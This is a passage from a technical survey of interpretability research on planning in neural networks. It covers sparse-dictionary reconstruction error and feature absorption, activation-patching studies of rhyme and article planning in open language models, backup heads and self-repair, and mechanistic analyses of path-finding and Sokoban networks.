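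If the activity that a sparse dictionary fails to reconstruct were random noise, it couldn't contain a planner. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee called these reconstruction errors "pathological" because they raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size did. Others replied that the comparison was unfair because random changes spread evenly over all directions mostly fall where real activity is rare. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) used random changes that resemble real activity and found that the errors of standard dictionaries behaved much like them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that the model responds to reconstructions mostly as it does to real activity, apart from a small systematic shift.

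The reply makes the errors look less peculiar, but it doesn't help the case for exclusivity, because it suggests that leaving out the unreconstructed part disturbs a network about as much as a real change in its activity would.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a dictionary's reconstruction error can be predicted. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitted the best linear map from the vectors to the dictionary's errors, and tested it on held-out vectors. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A similar fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared size. Larger dictionaries also failed mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Pure noise would not follow these patterns. Engels, Smith and Tegmark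 infer that the dictionaries are mostly failing to learn some large subspaces.

As dictionaries grew, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank, but in the middle layers of two Gemma models the remainder stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude in dictionary size. A new dictionary trained on the remainder left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part. The first dictionary's features were also slightly harder to interpret. The remainder therefore seems to contain fewer undiscovered features, though a gap of five percentage points is weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind. Both parts raised the model's loss, each roughly in proportion to its size.

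The stubborn part also bears on how much larger dictionaries can help. Gao and colleagues found that their error curves fit much better with a constant added, a floor that no increase in size removes. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted

error = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of features. This gives an error of about 31% with 16,000 features, 22% with a million and 19.5% with 67 million. The floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation from one family of dictionaries, so a different method might get below it. Gao and colleagues suggested unstructured noise as one explanation, since dictionaries trained on pure random data improved very slowly. Doubling the number of features would cut their error by about 3%, compared with about a sixth of the reducible error for GPT-2. Another possibility is dense structure, meaning information spread over many directions at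 once on nearly every token. A sparsity penalty makes such information expensive to represent, however useful it is to the network.

All these averages come from fairly ordinary text, but the tools work worst on unusual inputs, which researchers are least likely to have tested. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike a model's training data often have larger errors and need more features to describe them. In an extreme case from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so the team couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

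### Good reconstruction without the right features

A dictionary could reproduce a network's activity well and still describe it wrongly. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce every vector perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a separate feature for each possible vector. Such a dictionary would list the network's states without showing how they are built.

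No one has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers test feature recovery on artificial data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each data point from about 20 of them. They matched the dictionaries to the data, with exactly 3,200 features and the correct average number active. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some direction in the dictionary was above 0.8.

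| How often true features occur | Explained variance | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by three other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | about 0.67 for the three other designs | 99.9% | almost none |
| A few often, most rarely | 0.71 | 43% | 7–9% |

The second row is more like real language, and almost all the features the dictionaries recovered there were among the most frequent. This is worrying for research on planning, because a plan for one particular word would occur rarely. The TopK result shows the failure isn't inevitable, at least when the data are simple. But a researcher couldn't tell from explained variance alone which dictionary had succeeded.

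Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used more realistic data in *SynthSAEBench*. Their 16,384 features, in 768 dimensions, are correlated and form hierarchies, so that a feature for a breed of dog is active only when the feature for dogs is. They gave the dictionaries just 4,096 features, reasoning that real models have more features than any dictionary. They then scored how well each dictionary feature detected its closest true feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88 out of 1, while probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974. But Matryoshka reconstructed the data poorly. Matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, gave the best reconstructions, but its features matched the true ones badly. When the true features were packed more tightly, matching pursuit reconstructed the data better but recovered fewer of them,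 because it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

Some evidence also comes from networks trained on chess games, where the correct description of the board is known. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that single features in the best dictionaries scored 0.48 at identifying properties of the board, while linear probes on the same activity scored 0.98. The activity contained this information, but the dictionaries did not represent it with separate features.

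For ordinary language models, researchers rely on indirect tests of sparse dictionaries, such as whether someone can predict a feature's activity from its description. Korznikov and colleagues checked these tests by training dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and requiring each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the restricted ones scored 0.88. On a test that edits facts, such as which country Paris is in, the fully trained dictionaries scored 0.72 and the restricted ones 0.73.

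The comparison is a little unfair to dictionaries because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a perpendicular component of 0.6 that was learned without constraint. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. They didn't test transcoders and say that their numbers may not apply to them. But the evidence strongly supports their narrower conclusion that a dictionary can pass the standard tests without having found the model's features.

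Some of the tests used to evaluate sparse dictionaries are poor. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checked several of them on artificial data for which the right answer was known. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* highlights one result, in which a test ranked a dictionary made of a quarter of the true features, with exactly correct activations, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

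### Split and absorbed plans

A dictionary may contain everything needed to reconstruct a plan and still make the plan hard to find. This can happen through feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace one general one. The missing "during" feature in Haiku was an example, and Ameisen and colleagues found that such features became narrower as their transcoders grew.

Splitting need not reflect anything in the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes data drawn from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower training loss on this data than the best dictionary of two features. The survey also cites a GPT-2 dictionary that spread one binary fact, the order of names in a sentence, over at least ten features, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. If a dictionary split a planning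 concept this way, a researcher who suppressed one of the features would see an effect on only a few prompts and might conclude that the model usually doesn't plan.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network has a feature V for "the next noun starts with a vowel" and a feature A for "the next noun is accountant". A is active only when V is, each has strength 1 when active, and their directions v and a are at right angles. On the accountant prompt, the activity is v + a. A faithful dictionary has one feature for each direction. Both are active on this prompt, so the sparsity loss is 2 (with λ = 1).

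Training can lower this loss by changing both features. The dictionary's V feature now reads v − δa, and its A feature writes a + δv, where δ is between 0 and 1. On the accountant prompt, V has an activation of 1 − δ and A has an activation of 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)v + (a + δv) = v + a

The reconstruction is still perfect, but the sparsity loss has fallen to 2 − δ. At δ = 1, V does not activate on the accountant prompt, and A supplies the contributions of both features. V still activates normally for other nouns that start with a vowel.

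| Next noun | Active in the faithful dictionary | Active after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "accountant" | V and A | A only |
| Another noun that starts with a vowel | V | V |

A researcher who had identified V as the feature that chooses between "a" and "an" would find it inactive here and might report that the model hadn't prepared the article in advance. The reconstruction error is zero, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the general form of this argument, but notes that the argument covers one family of dictionaries and doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

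In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a feature that detects words starting with S fairly well does not activate on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" carries the information about its first letter instead, a pattern called absorption. Removing that feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, while removing any other feature had little effect. Across many dictionaries, measured absorption rates for first letters reached about 35%, and they rose as the dictionaries became larger and sparser. These rates depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and nobody has measured absorption for plans.

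Using a small dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because a dictionary with too few features merges concepts that tend to occur together. A planned word that nearly always appears with a certain topic might then share a feature with that topic, and a researcher would probably label the feature with the topic alone.

### Larger dictionaries and other decompositions

Dictionary methods are young and improving, but the models they are used to study are also growing. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger transcoders had lower error and more interpretable features in both models they studied. However, Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Computation is already a constraint. Training one public collection of more than 400 dictionaries, for models of at most 27 billion parameters, took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

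Changing the design may help more than adding features. Matryoshka dictionaries must reconstruct the network's activity using only their first few features, then with progressively larger groups, which encourages general concepts to come first. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a comparison of seven designs in which expanding the dictionary from about 4,000 features to 65,000 made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka. However, the training method creates this hierarchy, and the network may not use the same one.

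End-to-end dictionaries aim to limit changes in the model's behaviour directly, by training on its output instead of its activity. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), they used fewer active features than standard dictionaries for a similar increase in the model's loss, but reproduced the original activity much less accurately. The version trained only on the output also learned different features from different random starting points. It may preserve the network's output while misdescribing how the network produces it, which is a serious drawback when looking for a second planner that produces the same output as the first.

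Some representations may not suit a dictionary of straight directions. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model represents the number of characters so far in a line of text as a position along a curve. A model planning a rhyme could use such a count to judge how much room remains before it. A dictionary covers the curve with many local features, each active over a short stretch, so no single feature describes the whole curve. In 2026 experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, five dictionary designs all needed far more features to cover curved representations than the curves' dimensions would suggest.

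Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights into components, few of which matter on any one input. This is attractive for exclusivity because the weights, unlike the activity, are the same on every prompt. So far researchers have applied it only to toy networks and to one model with about 100 million parameters, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no independent audits of it. The Jacobian lens already works on large models and selects directions by their effect on output. But it covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its inventors describe it as approximate and incomplete. It could miss a plan for a phrase, or for a position in a game that the model never puts into words.

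Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the one the network computes. The two would agree on every prompt the researchers had used but could differ on a new one.

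## Intervention experiments that compare planning across models and tasks

Researchers can also look for plans without a sparse dictionary. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts, copy the activation vector at one position from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. Copying the whole vector avoids reconstruction error. Three studies from 2026 used patching or other interventions to test open models on rhyming couplets. Their results differ on how common planning is, and none shows that the mechanism it found is the only one.

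### Rhymes that a model encodes but may not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They began with probes that use the activity at one position to predict the last word of a couplet's second line. At the line break, that word is about eight tokens away. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but on couplets they did much better. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break were clearly more accurate than probes at the start of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

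This is consistent with large models in all three families planning their rhymes at the line break, but it doesn't show that they do. A model that attends to the last word of the first line while processing the line break will encode the rhyme there whether or not it uses that information later. Ma and Rui therefore tested whether the models use it. They paired first lines that differ in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced activity from the "fright" run with activity from the "fear" run. Then they counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear".

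In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activity at the line break in a single layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. In the other 13 models, replacing it in every layer at once worked at most 7% of the time. Most of those models take the rhyme from the last word, where the same replacement worked 76% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 75% for Llama-3.1-70B.

The 63% figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The measure also counts only how the line ends, so it tests forward planning but not whether the plan shaped the words before the ending.

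Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap, in another task, between the information a probe can decode and the information a model uses. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of four common animals the model would choose, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that led to a different animal, the models they tested wrote the other animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original. Dong and colleagues had earlier treated this kind of probe success as evidence of planning.

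A failed intervention is also limited evidence against planning. If the model had encoded the animal at earlier positions too, those copies would have remained after the replacement. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might be involved, in which case changing the animal would require changing all of them. They still doubt that the models planned, because the words before the animal, such as "small" and "curious", could describe many animals.

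### Five attention heads that seem to do nothing

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They replaced the output of one head at a time across 19 layers, and no single head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word, and replaced the outputs of the top heads together. Replacing the top three had almost no effect, but replacing the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

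Path patching, a stricter test, gave a stronger result. The researchers changed only the activity at the last word and recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise unmodified run. The model produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, or 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector. Random groups of heads had no effect, and neither did MLP layers at the line break.

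Tests of single heads can miss a mechanism like this. For example, suppose that each of five heads adds 1 point to the original rhyme and that other parts of the network add 2 more. Replacing a head moves its point to the new rhyme.

| Heads replaced | Points for the original rhyme | Points for the new rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |

The original rhyme keeps the higher score until the fourth head is replaced. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore show no effect for any of the five, although together they supply five of the seven points. The real heads may combine in a more complicated way, but the same problem arises whenever any one of several parts can be removed without effect as long as the others remain.

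For the same reason, a one-at-a-time search would miss a second planner spread over several heads. Testing every group isn't possible, since 600 heads form more than 600 billion groups of five. Ma and Rui could narrow the search because they knew which word the heads should attend to, but their ranking would place a planner near the bottom if it read from somewhere else. Testing larger groups can also obscure a mechanism that a smaller group reveals, since the success rate of path patching fell to 32% when the top 15 heads were replaced.

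### One model, several ways of planning

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, where the model had to choose "a" or "an" before the answer, as in "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. In a similar task about counting animals, some of the smaller models got the number right but the verb wrong, writing "there are 1 dog", so not all of their errors came from failing to find the answer.

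The researchers tested whether the planned word influences the article by changing the transcoder features for that word. Where a model had correctly chosen "an", setting those features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying them by five made it much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. The interventions had little effect on prompts that called for "a", probably because "a" is the default.

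Hanna and Ameisen tested whether an "accountant" feature promotes the token "an" directly by repeating the interventions with all the other features frozen. Most of the effect disappeared, so the planning feature works largely through intermediate features that determine the article, which is good evidence of backward planning. But the planning features carried only a small share of the total influence on the output. They think much of the rest comes from features that promote articles in general, without favoring "a" or "an". That is plausible, but they did not rule out that some of it comes from another planning mechanism.

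The same 14-billion-parameter model behaved differently on couplets, where it seemed to improvise for most of the second line. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line made it attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tried to change the plan by suppressing the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and injecting features for another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They normally rhyme about 60% of the time.

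The words in between also changed, by more than random sampling would explain. To test whether these changes made the new rhyme more likely, the researchers removed the last word and had the steered model complete both the new line and the original one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both. The features affected the whole line, but there was little sign of backward planning.

The model did plan more locally in some couplets. In a line ending "in the night", for example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote the word. Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer continuations of simple stories. In at most 10% of its outputs, the largest model used the target word, adapted the preceding words to fit it and remained coherent.

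Hanna and Ameisen base their view that models learn to plan piecemeal on these results. They attribute this pattern partly to how common each task is and how much it matters for reducing the training loss. Their experiments in other languages show how much a feature-based search can miss. On a Spanish task that requires choosing between "el" and "la", they found few planning features, and intervening on those features had little effect.

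In Chinese, a noun often needs a measure word before it, much as English uses "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". On ten Chinese sentences, swapping the features that represent the planned noun changed the measure word as expected in up to 52% of cases. Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect, so part of it must pass through later MLP layers. The attribution graphs often contained no feature for the particular measure word, which means the transcoder missed a step in the plan that the intervention detected.

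Two other studies fit the piecemeal account. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found that Gemma-2-2B improvises on the couplet task, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. On programming problems, Gemma-2-2B alternates between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analysed which questions on a planning benchmark different models answer correctly, and found evidence for two abilities instead of a single general one. That evidence comes from test scores, though, and two abilities need not correspond to two mechanisms.

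### Why the studies disagree

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, describe implicit planning as universal. They report it in all 23 open models they tested, which range from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhymes, they collected the model's activity on 85 first lines that end in that rhyme. To steer from one rhyme to another, they added the vector

v = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

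at a single position in a single layer. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes.

They also tested backward planning by removing a couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then having the model complete what was left. For example, one couplet whose first line ended in "brick" was reduced to "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model often adds "trick" without having seen "brick", the words in the fragment already lead towards the rhyme. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the lines had been written under steering, the models completed them with the new rhyme at similar rates.

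Qwen3-14B appears in all three couplet studies, so it provides a direct comparison.

| Study | Intervention | Result for Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| *Where's the Plan?* | Replace all activity at one position | New rhyme 63% of the time at the last word, 7% at the line break |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Suppress some rhyme features and inject others | New rhyme about 40% of the time, with little preparation for it |
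| Maar and colleagues | Add the average difference between two rhymes | New rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes, with preparation above chance |

Part of the disagreement comes from the position of the intervention. Maar and colleagues chose the position and layer that worked best for each model, and in couplets, intervening at the last word always worked. Ma and Rui's main result concerns the line break. The two studies largely agree where they overlap, since both found that intervening at the line break works in Gemma-3-27B and fails in the Qwen and Llama models. Maar and colleagues also found that it works in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

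A successful intervention at the last word is weaker evidence of planning. In the early layers, activity at that position mostly encodes the word itself, so replacing "fright" with "fear" there is close to editing the prompt. A model that improvised the whole line and looked up the rhyme at the end would respond the same way. The regeneration test is more informative, because the words such a model writes in the middle of the line should not favour the rhyme. Subject matter might still explain some of the effect. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which could end in "light" without any plan to rhyme.

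For Maar and colleagues, a plan need only encode some property of a later word, such as its rhyme. When they tried to steer between the specific words "night" and "light", they could shift the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Fewer models would count as planners if a plan had to specify a particular word, as Haiku's plan did with "rabbit".

The two tests of backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two lines, so a small contribution from the middle words would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which left the middle words as the only source of the rhyme. The most likely explanation is that Qwen3-14B's plan only weakly affects the words before the rhyme.

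These results don't show that any model has only one planning mechanism. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. The same heads contributed little when the model answered questions whose answers begin with "a" or "an", and a head in a later layer appeared important instead. Steering towards a different answer changed the article in all 23 models, so most of them probably have at least two planning circuits that differ in detail. However, the researchers traced the heads mainly in one model.

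The researchers also ran a small test on Gemma-3-27B to distinguish planning from improvising. In the prompt, there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and the model normally continues with "are 3". Steering towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers supplied the word "is" instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have changed a representation of the answer, not just the verb.

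### Plans that shift during generation

An intervention at the line break tests a plan at one moment, but a model might replace its plan as it writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that models do this regularly. They treat planning as inference over complete responses. If I is the prompt and s is a possible response,

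P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

where P(s) is the model's general expectation about responses of that kind and P(I | s) measures how well the response fits the prompt. A prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to the model, so the fit is uncertain and the general expectation dominates. As the model adds text of its own, the context becomes more familiar. The plan should then move towards what the prompt actually requires and stop changing.

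In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B wrote lists of 60 random guesses at people's heights. The researchers used regression to predict later guesses from the models' activity. This activity predicted the next few numbers much better than distant ones. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three numbers, predictions improved as the list grew. The explained variance rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and approached 1.0 for Qwen.

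Yan and colleagues interpret this as the models settling on a plan. However, the models always chose the most likely next token, and a list that had fallen into a repeating pattern would also become predictable. The researchers did not change the models' internal activity to see whether the numbers changed, so the result shows only that the activity contained information about later numbers.

In the other experiment, the models had to continue a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve. For a curve centred on 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When the list was Llama's own earlier output, the average was 9.4, as the theory predicts. But Qwen's first numbers never differed significantly between the two kinds of list, and for a curve centred on −30, Llama's first number was slightly worse when it continued its own output.

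The evidence for false first steps, which comes from number lists, is therefore suggestive at best. But if plans do shift, showing that one mechanism controls the plan at the start of a response would not show that it still does 50 tokens later.

### Backups and counterweights

When researchers remove part of a network, other parts often compensate, as Haiku's attention heads appeared to do in the "Aunt Sally" example. This self-repair can make an important mechanism look unimportant.

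The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the attention heads behind this behaviour, which they called indirect object identification. Three "name mover" heads help write "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduced the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 points, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

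Wang and colleagues had also introduced a completeness test, which checks whether a proposed circuit reacts to damage as the whole model does. If C is the circuit and S is the set of parts to remove, then

response(C) = lead with C alone − lead with C after removing S

incompleteness = | response(whole model) − response(C) |

For example, if removing S lowers the whole model's score by 0.3 points and the circuit's by 0.8, the incompleteness is 0.5. The difference shows that the circuit is missing something, even if nobody knows what. In the tests by Gong and colleagues, the primary circuit had an incompleteness of 0.47. The documented circuit still had an incompleteness of 0.30 after years of study of one simple behaviour in a small model.

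In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when one layer of Chinchilla, a larger language model from DeepMind, is disabled, other layers can compensate. They called this the Hydra effect. They also found late MLP layers that suppress the model's top candidate for the next token. Rushing and Nanda later attributed self-repair partly to the way networks rescale their activity and partly to neurons that stop opposing a signal once it disappears.

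Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from a part that does nothing. A simple case shows why. Let p be a primary part and b its backup, both equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed, and let the output be

y = p + (1 − p)b

When p and b are both present, the output y is 1. Removing b or changing it slightly leaves y at 1, because p multiplies b's contribution by zero. A useless part would give the same results. But without p, y depends entirely on b.

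Their method therefore measures each head's effect before and after removing the primary heads, and looks for heads whose effect grows. It ranked the eight known backups far above most other heads. Adding its top eight heads to the primary circuit reduced the incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. On other mechanisms, the ranking correlated only weakly with measured repair (0.12 on average). Researchers must also supply the primary heads, so the method can look for a backup to a known planner but not for a planner that works independently.

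Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the judgement, varied the strength of that signal, and measured how later units responded. For most of these units, the contribution to the correct answer followed a straight line:

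E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed signal. The coefficient γ is fixed, and "own" is what the unit contributes without the signal. Suppose that own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model, the unit contributes −2, so it opposes the answer. Without the signal, it contributes +1, so it supports the answer. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, although it may seem to compensate for the missing signal.

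Of 81 later units, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of those were counterweights with a negative γ. Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in the GPT-2 circuit were also counterweights with a negative γ. If this explanation holds generally, backups are easier to find, because they are already active in the intact model and the network's weights partly indicate how strongly they respond. Recovery after damage would also be weak evidence of a second planner, because a unit that merely holds back a strong signal would produce the same recovery. However, apart from the GPT-2 circuit, Ahmad and colleagues studied only a single-word judgement, and they leave open whether the rule applies when models generate longer text.

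*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both processes in Pythia-410M, a small open model. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, the backup response grew and suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to later heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the loss of that direct input can't fully explain it.

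Planning research has one clear case of redundancy. Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. With either one blocked, the model still planned its rhymes well, although its lines led up to the rhyme best when it could attend to both. With both blocked, it rhymed badly. In Ma and Rui's experiments on the same model, replacing the activity in every layer at the last word changed the rhyme 85% of the time, and doing the same at the line break changed it 67% of the time. These rates add up to more than 100% because the line break gets the rhyme from the last word, so the two routes overlap.

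Someone who blocked only the line break could wrongly conclude that Gemma-3-27B doesn't use it. Blocking both positions doesn't prove that the model has no other way to plan a rhyme. Any rhyming mechanism needs information about what to rhyme with, so cutting off that information would disable all such mechanisms, however many the model has.

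## Game-playing and path-finding networks examined in detail

Small networks trained on a single task are easier to examine in full than large language models. Researchers have examined each part of a network that finds paths in trees and of another that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and they can explain what most of the parts do. A third, much larger network plays chess. Its lookahead is well documented, but it often plays a different move from the one its lookahead finds.

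### Three mechanisms for finding a path

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Its input lists the edges of a 16-node tree and then names a goal and the root. The network must output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. To choose the right branch at a fork, it has to trace edges several levels further down before it writes the next node. It found the complete path in 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

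The path-finding network's main mechanism is backward chaining, which starts at the goal and works back towards the root. Suppose the path is R → A → B → G and the network has just read the root, R. In layer 1, the attention head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position for B now also contains A. The same head copies the goal, G, to the last position, where the network makes its prediction. The head in layer 2 finds the edge that ends in G and copies its start, B, to the last position. The head in layer 3 does the same for B and retrieves A, which is the correct next node. This is planning in the strict sense, because the network uses B, a node it will output later, to find A.

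Each layer after the first can climb one edge, and the network must finish the climb before it writes the next node, so a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, or five in this case. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even one-layer transformers can learn this kind of task if they write out the intermediate steps, working from the goal up to the root and then reversing the path.

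To test their account, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 contributes only the node two edges above the goal, then its output on one tree should work equally well on any other tree with the same node in that place. The researchers swapped head outputs between such trees and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

recovered = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (intact loss − random loss)

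The random loss, about 3.56, is the loss from giving all 35 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability. If the intact network had a loss of 0.06 and the swaps raised it to 0.41, the score would be (3.56 − 0.41) / (3.56 − 0.06), or 90%. For paths of up to five edges, the actual score was close to 100%.

This test is demanding because the swap scrambles everything in a head's output that is irrelevant under the account. If the heads also carried a second plan that the network needed, the score would have dropped. But the network has two other mechanisms that the score on short paths did not reveal. They became apparent on longer paths, where the same swaps made the network give wrong answers with high confidence.

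One mechanism runs the same climb from several other nodes at once. It stores the results at the positions of tokens that the network no longer needs, such as commas, which the researchers call register tokens. If the last position contains B → C → G and a register contains A → E → B, the network can join them at B and connect A to G. Each register tends to start from the same node every time, and it does so before the network has processed the goal, so many of the stored paths go unused. When the researchers replaced the registers' activity after layer 4, performance did not change for goals up to four edges away and barely changed at five, but it fell sharply for more distant goals.

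The other mechanism is a rough one-step lookahead in the last two layers. Each edge raises the score of the node where it starts and lowers the score of the node where it ends. These effects roughly cancel for a node in the middle of the tree, but a leaf has no outgoing edges, so its score only falls. The heads skip the edges out of the current node, so its children aren't penalized, and any child with children of its own gets a higher score. The mechanism therefore favors children that aren't dead ends as the next step in the path.

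Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the scrubbing test without disturbing what the last two heads read from the registers and the ends of edges. They recovered most of the performance on paths of every length. The three mechanisms together therefore seem nearly sufficient, but this version of the test is more lenient because it preserves all information from those two sources. A fourth mechanism that used them would also add to the score.

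### Plans on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with rewards for solving levels and no built-in planner. The network solves 77% of medium-difficulty levels, and 81% with six extra computation steps before its first move.

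The network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and keeps the channels' values for the next move. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand.

| Type of channel | Number | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave each square |
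| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the player's figure will leave each square |
| Combined path | 29 | Two or more of these directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move to make now |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly the targets, sometimes boxes or the player's figure |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three rows make up the 59 path channels. A high value in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will go down when the player pushes it, so anyone can read the plan directly from the grid. Earlier studies read the plan with probes, but the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with it. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box and agent channels and made the network take a different move in 88% of attempts.

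The network builds its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that compute each square's new value from the squares around it. Some kernels take the board as input and activate squares next to boxes and targets. Others extend paths from these squares one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two paths meet. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.

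Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop paths from running through them. The extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones, so a path that reaches a dead end is gradually erased backwards from that end, and a weaker alternative can then grow. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. Separate long-term channels are not subject to this competition and store moves planned for 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

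Each part of this account has some causal support. In a level with two equally good paths, both paths stayed active when the researchers removed the kernels through which the directions compete. Making the negative values next to a path positive prevented pruning in 85% of cases in the long-term channels. The same change in the short-term channels prevented it in only 49%. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as selecting between competing directions.

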